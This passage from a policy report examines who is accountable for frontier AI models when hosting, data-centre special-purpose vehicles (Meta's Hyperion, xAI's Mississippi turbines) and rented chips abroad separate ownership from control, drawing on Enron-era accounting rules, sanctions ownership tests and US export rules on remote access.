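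The appeals court's reasoning depends on who designs the model, so buying Claude from a different cloud company doesn't avoid the restriction. Hosting could reduce part of the risk, because Anthropic would find it hard to change a copy already in use if AWS runs it in accounts that Anthropic can't enter. But Anthropic still trains every new version, and a customer that upgrades has to accept whatever Anthropic built into it.

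The ban, like Hadfield's proposed penalty for buying unregistered models, makes buyers ask questions that a regulator would otherwise have to ask. But without a register of which products contain which models, every contractor has to make the same enquiries, and even an honest supplier may not know the answer.

### Should a host have duties of its own?

The cloud companies can reasonably argue that a host is a neutral supplier. AWS didn't train Claude and doesn't choose what customers ask it. Its documentation makes customers responsible for their prompts and the answers they generate. If Claude helps with an attack, AWS may be unable to tell whether Anthropic's training was at fault or the customer had found a new way around the safeguards. Anthropic has the test results and the engineers, so it can investigate and correct the model.

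Privacy is a further objection. Many businesses choose Bedrock because neither the developer nor, in most cases, AWS staff can read their prompts. A general duty to look for misuse would mean checking every customer's confidential work to find a few criminals. It would also give Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop their own models, a legal reason to study how customers use a competitor's models. And if both host and developer had to report every incident, regulators would get duplicate reports, or each company might assume the other had reported it.

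These objections are stronger against a duty to monitor everything than against a duty to pass on what a host already knows. AWS keeps the Fable traffic and checks it, and its staff can read what the checks flag. Requiring AWS to warn Anthropic about a suspected catastrophe would add little cost and no new surveillance. AWS has itself accepted some wider responsibility. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, which AWS published when Fable 5 was about to return to Bedrock, says the company considers its responsibilities to "the Internet and society as a whole" as well as to its customers, although nobody can enforce that statement of intent.

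The hosts' best reply is that developers can solve this by contract. Anthropic made human review a condition of selling Fable on Bedrock, and AWS agreed, so Anthropic could also insist on a warning within 24 hours. But the reviewer changed from Anthropic to AWS within months of the launch, while the reporting laws stayed the same. A warning clause could disappear just as quickly, and a regulator can't enforce a contract it isn't a party to.

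Contracts are also less useful for models with downloadable weights. AWS, for example, both runs and sells Qwen. A host can often offer such a model without negotiating with the developer, who then has little power to demand warnings and may not know who the hosts are. A law that requires only developers to report is least effective for these models.

A fairer rule would probably give a few duties to whichever company runs a model for others. That company would have to warn the developer about serious incidents it discovers, report them to the regulator if it can't reach the developer, keep a record of where each request ran, and stop serving a model when a regulator lawfully orders it to. These duties would fall on AWS for Bedrock and on Anthropic for Foundry, although the cloud provider bills the customer in both cases. Banking law already regulates some cloud suppliers directly because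 banks depend on them.

Such a rule would miss a customer that rents bare chips and installs a downloaded model itself. That customer would be running the model, and the cloud company might know only how many chips it had rented out and who was paying.

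## Data-centre vehicles at Meta and xAI, and the accounting test left by Enron

A company set up only to own a data centre usually knows even less about what runs there than a cloud company that rents out bare chips. AI developers now rely on many such special-purpose vehicles (SPVs). Accountants have long had to decide when an SPV counts as part of its sponsor, and the US rule grew out of the collapse of Enron, a Texas energy company.

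### Enron's partnerships and the 3% rule

In 2000 Enron had the seventh-largest revenue of any American company, according to *Enron*, a chronology written for Congress (Anderson, 2002). It also did business with partnerships that borrowed money and held assets but did not appear in its accounts.

Consolidation means accounting for a group of companies as one. If a company consolidates a vehicle, the vehicle's debts appear among its own. Any profit it made on sales to the vehicle is removed, because a group can't make money by trading with itself. Without consolidation, the company's accounts show little more than its investment in the vehicle. Suppose a company sells a power station to its own unconsolidated vehicle for $100 million more than the station cost. It could report most of that $100 million as profit, while the loan that paid for the purchase stayed out of its accounts.

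In the 1990s American accountants generally let a sponsor leave a vehicle out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. Equity is the money lost first if the vehicle does badly. A vehicle with $500 million of assets therefore needed only $15 million of outside equity. Loans could pay for the other $485 million, and the sponsor could guarantee them.

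Some of Enron's partnerships failed even this test. Chewco Investments, which an Enron employee managed, had invested in a second partnership, Joint Energy Development Investments (JEDI), but had too little genuine outside equity of its own. Without Chewco as an independent partner, Enron had no reason to leave JEDI out of its accounts either. On 8 November 2001 Enron told the US securities regulator that it should have consolidated Chewco and JEDI from November 1997, and a subsidiary of a third partnership, LJM1, from 1999 (Enron, 2001).

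Enron estimated that the corrections would cut its profit by $96 million for 1997, $113 million for 1998, $250 million for 1999 and $132 million for 2000, a total of $591 million. The restatement also included a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity that the company had announced a few weeks earlier. Enron warned investors to stop relying on any of its accounts from 1997 to the middle of 2001, according to News On 6's *BELEAGUERED Enron, big Texas energy company, restates earnings*. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December, 24 days after the restatement.

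Enron had broken the 3% rule, but the rule was also flawed. It was based on how much an outsider had invested, which a sponsor could arrange, and gave little weight to who would bear losses on the other 97%.

### From expected losses to power

In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, changed the test for when a company must consolidate a vehicle. If a vehicle had too little equity to support itself, the company that would bear most of its expected losses, or receive most of its expected gains, had to consolidate it, even if that company held few of its shares.

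This let many banks leave the structured investment vehicles they sponsored out of their accounts. The vehicles sold short-term notes to investors and used the money to buy longer-term assets, including securities backed by American mortgages. A bank could get outside investors to take the first losses, then calculate that they would bear most of the expected losses. In 2007 investors stopped buying the notes. Several banks then took their vehicles back, often without being contractually obliged to, because letting the vehicles fail would have damaged the banks' reputations. Citigroup brought about $49 billion of assets back onto its accounts in December 2007. The banks' calculations had covered only what they had promised to pay, and so left out this voluntary support.

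The board tightened the test in 2009. A company must now consolidate such a vehicle if it has both:

- the power to direct the activities that most affect how the vehicle performs economically;
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive gains, that could be significant to the vehicle.

This is a better test of control than counting shares, but it depends much more on judgement than the 3% rule did. A company can bear a lot of risk and still leave a vehicle out of its accounts if someone else makes the main decisions. If Alder guaranteed the outside fund against losses on Alder Compute, it would meet the second condition but not necessarily the first. And if two unrelated companies have to agree on every important decision, neither has the power alone, so possibly nobody consolidates the vehicle.

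### Hyperion: Meta as builder, tenant and minority owner

Meta is building a data-centre campus called Hyperion in Louisiana. In October 2025 it put the project into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%, the same split as in Alder Compute. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) put the development cost at about $27 billion, which covers the buildings and the long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connections, but chips aren't listed.

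Meta contributed land and half-built facilities. Blue Owl provided around $7 billion in cash, and Meta received a one-off payment of $3 billion from the venture, according to Verdict's *Meta, Blue Owl Capital create JV for Hyperion data centre campus*. Much of the money is borrowed. Meta named the bond investor PIMCO among the lenders, and Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds. Under the old rule, the threshold would have been $810 million, or 3% of $27 billion. Bonds funded part of Blue Owl's contribution, but even if seven-eighths of its $7 billion was borrowed, the remaining amount, about $875 million, would have met that threshold.

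Fortune called the venture by its nickname, Beignet. According to findvalue23's *Study*, an investor's blog post, a company called Laidley will own the finished campus, and Beignet will own Laidley. Neither name indicates that Meta was involved.

Meta will rent the whole campus. The leases run for four years at first, with options to extend. The blog findvalue23 described five four-year periods starting in June 2029, and said that splitting the 20 years this way stops rating agencies from counting all the rent as debt. Short leases also reduce the liability in Meta's own accounts, because a tenant normally records a liability only for the period it is reasonably certain to stay.

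Lenders would usually dislike such an arrangement, since Meta could leave after four years and few other companies need a campus of this size. To reassure them, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain conditions apply, it must make a capped payment that depends on the campus's value at the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the guaranteed value is $20 billion, the campus is worth $14 billion and the cap is $5 billion. Meta would pay $5 billion of the $6 billion shortfall, and the investors would lose the other $1 billion. On findvalue23's timetable, the guarantee covers all four dates on which Meta could decline to renew.

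Meta has taken on other risks too. According to findvalue23, Meta must pay rent even if construction is late, in return for credits it gets back gradually. It must also cover costs above 105% of the budget. On a budget of $27 billion, the venture would bear the first $1.35 billion of any overrun and Meta the rest.

Meta therefore clearly meets the second condition of the accounting test. Hudson Labs' *Off-Balance Sheet Lease SPVs and VIEs* cites Meta's annual report, which put its maximum exposure to loss at $45.95 billion at the end of 2025, 25 times the $1.83 billion at which Meta valued its share of the venture. The maximum adds up items such as rent and future funding, so it isn't a forecast, and Meta would get the use of a data centre for its rent. But a passive investor with a 20% share would normally have far less at stake.

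Meta relied on the first condition to leave the venture out of its accounts. It stated in its annual report, as quoted by the financial publication IFR, that it lacked the power to direct the activities that most affected the venture's performance.

Whether this is right depends on which activities those are. Meta manages the construction and the property, will be the only tenant, and can decide every few years whether to stay. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) contrasts Meta, which knows how to operate data centres, with Blue Owl, an investment company. If building and running the campus well matters most, Meta seems to have the power.

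Meta can reasonably reply that a manager carrying out the owner's instructions doesn't control the owner, even if it knows the business better, and that a tenant deciding to leave is making a decision about its own business. On this view, the most important decisions are how to finance the campus, whether to sell it and whom to find as a new tenant if Meta leaves. Blue Owl could make those with its 80% stake. The details would be in the venture's agreements, particularly who approves the budget and who can dismiss the manager. Meta's position looks fairly strong for the years after the campus opens, but it is harder to accept for the construction period, when Meta manages the work and pays for large overruns.

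Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an independent watchdog that Congress created in 2002 after Enron, requires American auditors to use this label for parts of an audit that needed especially difficult judgement. IFR explained that the label doesn't qualify the auditor's opinion, but that investors should read it as a sign of a borderline call. IFR also thought Meta's statement was not entirely comforting for people who had bought the bonds for exposure to Meta. Those bondholders want to know that Meta will stand behind the campus, while Meta's accounting depends on Blue Owl being in charge of it.

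Meta, not Blue Owl, would still be responsible for an AI model trained at Hyperion, because Meta would order the training, supply the engineers and keep the weights. If a regulator forced Meta to consolidate the venture, billions of dollars of debt would move into Meta's accounts, but Meta would still be the model's developer.

The accounts can still help an investigator, because an American listed company has to describe its large interests in vehicles that it doesn't consolidate. Somebody who had found only the name Laidley on a property record could trace it to Meta this way, but the method doesn't work for private companies, which publish no such accounts.

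### xAI's chips and turbines

xAI has used a vehicle for the chips themselves. In late 2025 it arranged for outside investors and lenders to fund a company that would buy Nvidia processors for Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and rent them to xAI. The lenders rely mainly on the chips and the rent for repayment. This vehicle is closer to the model than Hyperion's owner is, because the weights have to be in the chips' memory while the model runs. But renting out a chip doesn't normally give the owner a password or any right to what the tenant keeps on it.

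Gas turbines in nearby Southaven, Mississippi, power Colossus 2. American law requires whoever owns or operates a major new source of air pollution to get a permit before construction begins, and at Southaven that could be several companies.

One is MZX Tech LLC. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, filed in federal court in April, xAI wholly owns MZX Tech, which is registered in Wyoming, has its main office in Texas and bought the site in July 2025. Another is Solaris Energy Infrastructure, an equipment company that operates turbines with xAI, according to The Daily Memphian's *XAI threatened with lawsuit under Clean Air Act* (2026). The third is xAI itself. At Colossus 1, an earlier data centre in Memphis, a different xAI affiliate, CTC Property, had applied for the turbine permit, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations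 of the Clean Air Act* (2026).

On 25 July 2025 Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about plans to build energy resources at "our property". The department's reply, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025), went to Mayo at xAI but described the permanent plant as the "separate standalone" project of MZX Tech. The department agreed that the portable turbines needed no permit in the meantime, because each would sit on a trailer and stay for less than 12 months.

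By July 2026 there were 69 of these turbines. That month the state and MZX Tech signed the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), in which they agreed that running the turbines without permits had not broken Mississippi's rules and set a shutdown date for each one. If MZX Tech kept to the schedule, it had retired 11 by early December. It is allowed to run the last one until July 2027. It also has a permit, granted in March 2026, to build 41 permanent turbines.

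The order doesn't mention xAI. The 2025 letter was addressed to xAI, but the order treats its requests as having been made to MZX Tech. It also describes the permanent turbines as the power source for MZX Tech's "advanced computing facilities". Someone who read only the order would think that a little-known Wyoming company was running one of the world's largest AI data centres.

Other people chose different companies:

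| Document | Companies it concerns |
| --- | --- |
| Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality letter, July 2025 | Addressed to xAI, about a project of MZX Tech |
| NAACP complaint, April 2026 | xAI and MZX Tech |
| Residents' noise lawsuit, June 2026 | xAI and SpaceX |
| Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality order, July 2026 | MZX Tech |

Constantin (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI and SpaceX hit with data-centre noise lawsuit* that the noise lawsuit is a proposed class action for about 10,000 residents. SpaceX had bought xAI in February 2026, so those residents sued the parent company. The NAACP had sent SpaceX its warning letter but sued neither SpaceX nor Solaris.

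### Why the NAACP sued the parent too

Owning all of MZX Tech doesn't by itself make xAI liable for MZX Tech's pollution. The NAACP therefore argues that xAI operated the plant, because it was involved in "managing, directing, or conducting operations" and in decisions about pollution. The wording is close to a test from *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court case under another environmental law. The Court held that a parent is directly liable if it runs its subsidiary's plant, particularly the operations that concern pollution. The plaintiff doesn't have to pierce the corporate veil, because the parent is liable for its own actions.

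Mayo's conduct is the best evidence for this, but his positions at both companies leave it open to dispute. He asked for the exemption in xAI's name, and the regulator replied to him at xAI. But he is also an officer of MZX Tech and could sign its air-pollution documents. In *Bestfoods* the court presumed that someone who works for both companies acts for the subsidiary when dealing with the subsidiary's business. xAI could say that Mayo was doing his MZX Tech job and merely used his xAI title. The NAACP can answer that he chose which title to use, and that he called the site "our property" while presenting himself as xAI's representative.

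xAI doesn't seem to have relied on the separation so far. In asking the court to dismiss the case, it argued that the turbines were exempt as mobile sources, that the NAACP had no right to sue and that lawsuits of this kind were unconstitutional, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). None of these arguments depends on which company ran the turbines. xAI's own warnings about the case would also make it awkward to describe the plant as somebody else's business. In an October brief to a federal appeals court, xAI and MZX Tech wrote that if the court stopped the turbines, Grok "would effectively cease to function" (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026)).

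The federal government sided with xAI. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the Justice Department asked the court to let the United States join as a plaintiff and then to dismiss the case. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), the department argued that the federal environmental agency had used its discretion to reject the NAACP's legal theory, and that the Constitution leaves such decisions to the executive branch.

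Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October 2026 that the federal government could join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but couldn't end it by itself (The Dispute Index, 2026, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*). The government then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit by itself (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

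On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but that the court wasn't bound by that view, and that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling removes xAI's main defence on the permits, but the judge has not yet decided whether xAI or MZX Tech is liable, or whether xAI counts as an operator.

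The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. For a single violation that began on 1 August 2025, when the first turbines arrived, the maximum had reached about $57 million by the day of the ruling. MZX Tech could presumably pay, because unlike Alder Training, it owns land and a power plant. Naming xAI matters more for the next site, because the company has already used one affiliate in Memphis and another in Southaven, and an order against MZX Tech alone wouldn't give a third affiliate a record of violations.

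### When a vehicle could hide who controls a model

These companies own buildings, chips or turbines. None is known to own a model's weights, and none decides what xAI or Meta trains, so a regulator looking for the developer can usually ignore them and ask who ordered the training.

One is a law that requires owners of computing equipment to report it. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that directed companies to report very large computing clusters that they acquired, developed or possessed. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If a vehicle owned the chips, it might accurately report their number and location without naming the developer using them. If developers had to report only chips they owned, a company that rented everything could truthfully report none. The American state laws avoid both problems by counting the operations used in training, regardless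 of who owns the chips. A future reporting law could avoid them by requiring the names of the owner, the operator and the main tenants.

Permits can also mislead officials about who uses a data centre. They are useful because a power plant's size gives a rough upper limit on the computing it can support, and the 27 turbines in the NAACP's complaint could generate 495 megawatts. But an air permit regulates pollution, so it doesn't have to name the developers whose models run on that power. In their October brief, xAI and MZX Tech said that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An official who assumed that all this computing was for Grok would overestimate xAI's training runs and miss two other developers.

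A default by the tenant could matter more. Suppose a developer stops paying rent on 100,000 chips. The chip vehicle can normally end the lease, and if it can't repay its loans after that, the lenders can take the chips and sell them or rent them to someone else. A bankruptcy court might delay this for months. During the delay, the developer's managers, the vehicle, its lenders and the court could each have some say in whether the model keeps running, and a regulator ordering a shutdown might have to write to all of them.

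The equipment could also contain a copy of a model. Weights in a chip's working memory disappear when the power goes off, but copies on storage drives remain. If the vehicle also owns the drives, a lender that takes them could get a usable copy of a frontier model, even though it has no title to the weights. Encryption would prevent this as long as the developer kept the key somewhere else. A well-drafted lease would also require the tenant to wipe the drives before returning them, though a bankrupt tenant may have no staff left to do it.

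Such defaults would be most likely in a general downturn, when many vehicles are in trouble at once. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought this made trouble in one area more likely to spread, according to Reuters in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker owns shares in a developer and also invests in a vehicle that buys its chips and rents them to that developer. If the developer fails, the chip maker may lose a customer and both investments.

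The Bank was concerned with financial stability, not AI safety, but the opacity is a problem for both. Lenders can hold rights that appear in no public register, such as a right to replace a data centre's manager after a missed payment. Contracts can also be a poor guide to what companies will do. Banks appeared contractually free to walk away from their vehicles in 2007, but they didn't. A cloud company or chip maker might likewise rescue a failing developer that it had no duty to help, and gain considerable influence over its models in return.

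Most of these rights only let a lender stop a model by taking away its machines, not retrain it or change its safeguards. But if the developer had pledged all its assets as security for a loan, those would normally include its intellectual property, and so the weights. After a default, the lender could then sell the model to a company that had never trained one. As long as the buyer only ran the model, the American state laws would still treat the failed company as its developer.

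## Chips rented across borders: US export rules and the parent company

A company can use AI chips in another country. A developer in Shanghai can rent processors in Osaka, train a model on them remotely and keep the finished weights wherever it likes. This is a problem for the United States, which has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 to make it harder for Chinese companies to train frontier models.

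Export law has traditionally controlled where goods go. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, advised in 2009 that its rules didn't cover supplying computing power through the cloud. It repeated that advice in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A rented chip stays where it is, so no goods cross a border. A Japanese company that had lawfully bought a chip could therefore rent it to a Chinese customer, even if an American exporter would have needed a licence to sell that customer the same chip.

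A delivery address also didn't show who owned the buyer, which could be a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. In October 2023 BIS began to consider the buyer's ultimate parent as well, meaning the company at the top of its ownership chain. An exporter of advanced chips now needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

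This headquarters test applied only to the company that received the chips. In the Alder example, an outside fund owns 80% of Alder Compute, which owns the chips in Norway. If the fund had its headquarters in Shanghai, an exporter would probably have needed a licence to deliver those chips, even though only Alder, an American company, would use them. If the fund were American and Alder Compute rented the chips to a Chinese developer, nobody would have needed a licence before November 2026.

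### Adding up to 50%

American sanctions use a different test, based on ownership shares. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they mostly can't do business. Under its 50% rule, the same restrictions apply to an unlisted company if listed holders together own at least half of it, directly or through other companies. For example, two listed holders with 25% each are enough (OFAC, 2014).

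| Shareholdings | Does the rule apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Two listed holders own 25% each of company A | Yes, because 25% + 25% = 50% |
| A listed holder owns 50% of B, which owns 50% of C | Yes, to both B and C |
| A listed holder owns 40% of D, which owns all of E | No, to neither |
| A listed holder owns 49% of F and makes all its decisions | No |

The rule passes the whole restriction down the chain through each holding of at least 50%. It doesn't multiply the percentages, which would give the listed holder 25% of C and 40% of E and make E the more obvious target. After four holdings of 50% in a row, the listed holder's real share of the last company is only 6.25%, but the restriction still applies.

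The 50% rule is also based on ownership, not control. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group's shares but appoints its whole board. If a foundation like that were on the Treasury's list, the rule wouldn't cover the company it controlled. The advantage is that a bank can add up percentages without judging who really runs a company.

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) makes this less simple. It warns that a listed person can keep an interest in property after giving it up on paper, and that OFAC looks at "underlying practical and economic realities". OFAC had already applied this approach in June 2025, when it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, $216 million for managing an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire on the list. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing company fell outside the 50% rule. But according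 to Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, GVA's senior managers had dealt personally with Kerimov and his nephew and knew that Kerimov still had an interest.

The law firm Davis Polk objected that nothing in the guidance stops this exception from overriding the rule. That seems a fair worry for anyone who deals with trusts or family companies. Still, GVA knew who was behind the investment, and the guidance mainly concerns people who only pretend to have given something up. A listed person who openly owns 49% of a company and runs it should still fall outside the rule.

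### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations that the American government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them the goods their listing covers. Until September 2025 the restrictions extended to a listed company's branches but not to its subsidiaries, because a subsidiary is a separate legal entity. To restrict a subsidiary, officials had to find it and list it separately.

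BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, replaced BIS's earlier approach with the Treasury's 50% test. In one of its examples, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a business, so the business falls under the restrictions, as does any company it half owns. If the two listed owners face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply, even if they come from the owner with the smaller share.

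BIS treats large minority holdings and shared directors as red flags that an exporter must investigate, though neither triggers the rule. If the exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but doesn't know how much, it must find out, apply for a licence or find an exemption before shipping. Liability is strict, so an exporter that makes an honest mistake about a customer's owners still breaks the rule.

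The Affiliates Rule had been in force for about six weeks when BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, with automatic return a year later. A few days before the rule was due to return, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extra two months, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. In early December 2026, therefore, a listed company's subsidiary is subject to the Entity List's restrictions only if BIS has listed it too.

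The suspension of the Affiliates Rule doesn't affect the separate headquarters test for advanced chips. That test covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore whether or not the parent is on any list. The Affiliates Rule would cover a much wider range of goods, and would apply to owners from any country, but only if they were on a list.

### Tencent in Japan and INF Tech in Indonesia

Press investigations in late 2025 described two arrangements in which Chinese companies rented chips that they couldn't have bought without a licence.

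The Chinese internet company Tencent reportedly used chips owned by Datasection, a Tokyo company that had moved from marketing services into data centres. Wccftech quoted a Financial Times report that Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for much of its stock of 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors. People familiar with the matter said the customer was Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. Benzinga (2025) confirmed that Datasection owned the processors and rented out their computing power. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* placed the data centres in Osaka and Sydney.

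The identification depends on anonymous sources. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered "I don't say yes; I don't say no" when asked about Tencent, according to Asianet Newsable.

INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, reportedly used about 2,300 Blackwell chips owned by the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...* traced the sale through Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Indosat bought the servers for around $100 million after Aivres helped it secure INF Tech as a customer. PC Gamer said the servers went to China, but Tom's Hardware placed them in Jakarta. Jakarta is much more likely, because lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the arrangement was legal, and a delivery to China would have needed a licence.

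| Company | What it owned or did | Rule in late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tencent's arrangement** | | |
| Nvidia | Supplied the chips | Licence needed only for certain destinations and buyers |
| Datasection | Owned the chips in Japan and Australia | Headquarters test, as the buyer; its headquarters are in Tokyo |
| An unnamed third party | Linked Datasection with Tencent | None known |
| Tencent | Rented computing power | None, because renting wasn't an export |
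| **INF Tech's arrangement** | | |
| Nvidia | Sold chips to Aivres | None that barred a sale to an American company |
| Inspur, a Chinese company | Owned a third of Aivres's parent | Entity List, since 2023 |
| Aivres | Built the servers and sold them to Indosat | Export rules, as the seller |
| Indosat | Owned the servers in Jakarta | Headquarters test, as the buyer |
| INF Tech | Rented computing power | None, because renting wasn't an export |

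Inspur is the only company in the table that the reports described as on the Entity List, but its listing made no difference. The Affiliates Rule was in force in October 2025, when the servers were reportedly installed, but Inspur's one-third share of Aivres was well short of the rule's threshold of half. The rule also covers only foreign companies, so it wouldn't have applied to Aivres however much Inspur owned. Inspur's share could at most have given somebody a reason to ask more questions.

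In both arrangements, legality depended on the companies that owned the chips, not on the company that would decide how to use them. If Tencent trained a frontier model in Osaka, Tencent, not Datasection, would count as the model's developer under the American state laws. INF Tech told the Wall Street Journal that it did no military research and complied with the export rules. Nothing in the reports contradicts this, and the OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025) recorded no breach by Tencent of the rules then in force.

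### The customer's parent

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, extended the headquarters test to a data centre's customers. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide each application case by case.

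"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that work together as one system count as one. A chip's total processing performance is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An Nvidia B200 can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 36,000, so around 330 of them reach the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total about seven times the threshold, and Tencent would exceed it with just over 2% of Datasection's 15,000 chips.

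The duty to get a licence extends beyond the original exporter. If a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving the chips, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs one. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If the press reports are right and the arrangements continue, this deadline applies to Datasection and Indosat. Tencent and INF Tech don't have to apply for a licence themselves, although the rule applies because of where they are headquartered.

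Putting the duty on the host makes sense because the host has the chips, can cut off the customer and will want to buy more from Nvidia. BIS has little leverage over a company in Shanghai that owns no American hardware.

The rules also depend again on where the chips are delivered. Deliveries of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is too high. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the sale. Indosat would therefore probably need a licence for another order like the one in 2025, even if all its customers were Indonesian.

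The exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, may be the hardest part for a host to apply. Tencent runs large social networks, so some of its rented computing could be exempt. To use the exception, Datasection would have to know both who Tencent was and what its software was doing, but a company that rents out bare chips often can't see what runs on them.

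A headquarters is also less definite than a shareholding. A company can have its registered office in one country, its chief executive in another and most of its engineers in a third. A joint venture owned equally by an American company and a Chinese one has no obvious ultimate parent. BIS expects data centre operators to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, but a licence depends on where the headquarters are.

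### Asking customers who they are

A headquarters test only works if the host knows who its customer is. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including beneficial owners, and to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with dangerous hacking abilities. The department doesn't seem to have completed the rule. It would have covered American cloud companies and their foreign resellers, so it would probably have missed Datasection and Indosat, which bought their own chips.

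The Remote Access Security Act would extend the export control law to cover remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it doesn't seem to have become law. BIS has managed without it by attaching conditions to the chips. The November rule requires a licence to supply chips for renting to certain customers, though it doesn't declare that renting is an export. The bill would still be useful if a data centre operator argued in court that BIS can't restrict what it does with chips it received lawfully years ago.

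Some companies have their own ownership tests. In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to bar any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. This test combines the two government ones, since it is based on shares, like the Treasury's, and on the location of headquarters, like BIS's. Unlike the Treasury's rule, it requires a majority, so a joint venture exactly half owned by companies based in China wouldn't meet that threshold.

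A company can adopt its own rule quickly, and Anthropic can refuse a customer without proving anything to a court. But Anthropic can only withhold its own products, and it can't compel anyone to reveal their owners. Checking ownership is even harder when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, which may know more about that customer than Anthropic does.

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to get at least 51% of their business from outside China. This test ignores ownership and is easy to check in a company's accounts, but it is a poor measure of how much computing Chinese companies get. A cloud company could earn $4 billion of its $10 billion revenue from China and pass, while one that earned all of its $5 million there would fail. BIS avoids this problem by limiting the amount of computing.

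### Cost, unknown owners and innocent subsidiaries

The most common complaint about ownership tests is that they cost too much. Before the Affiliates Rule, an exporter could search the official screening list for its customer's name. Under the rule, that list would no longer be complete, so the exporter would have to research the owners of every foreign customer, and the owners' owners. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save 245 licence applications, but that figure leaves out most of the work, which is checking thousands of ordinary customers who turn out not to need a licence.

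BIS replied that exporters should already be doing this research to comply with the Treasury's 50% rule, and that they can buy ownership data from specialist firms. This is a good answer for a large bank or chip maker, but a small manufacturer may never have needed such data, and even a large one would have to check its customers' owners against a second list.

Data from specialist firms also doesn't help when nobody outside a company knows who owns it. BIS pointed to opaque ownership structures in some countries. New York will require large AI developers to register their owners of 5% or more, but exporters mostly need this information about foreign companies that don't file it. An exporter that finds a listed shareholder with an unknown stake has to treat the customer as restricted until it learns more. This is safer than assuming the customer is unrestricted, but an honest company in a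 secretive country loses the order to competitors elsewhere.

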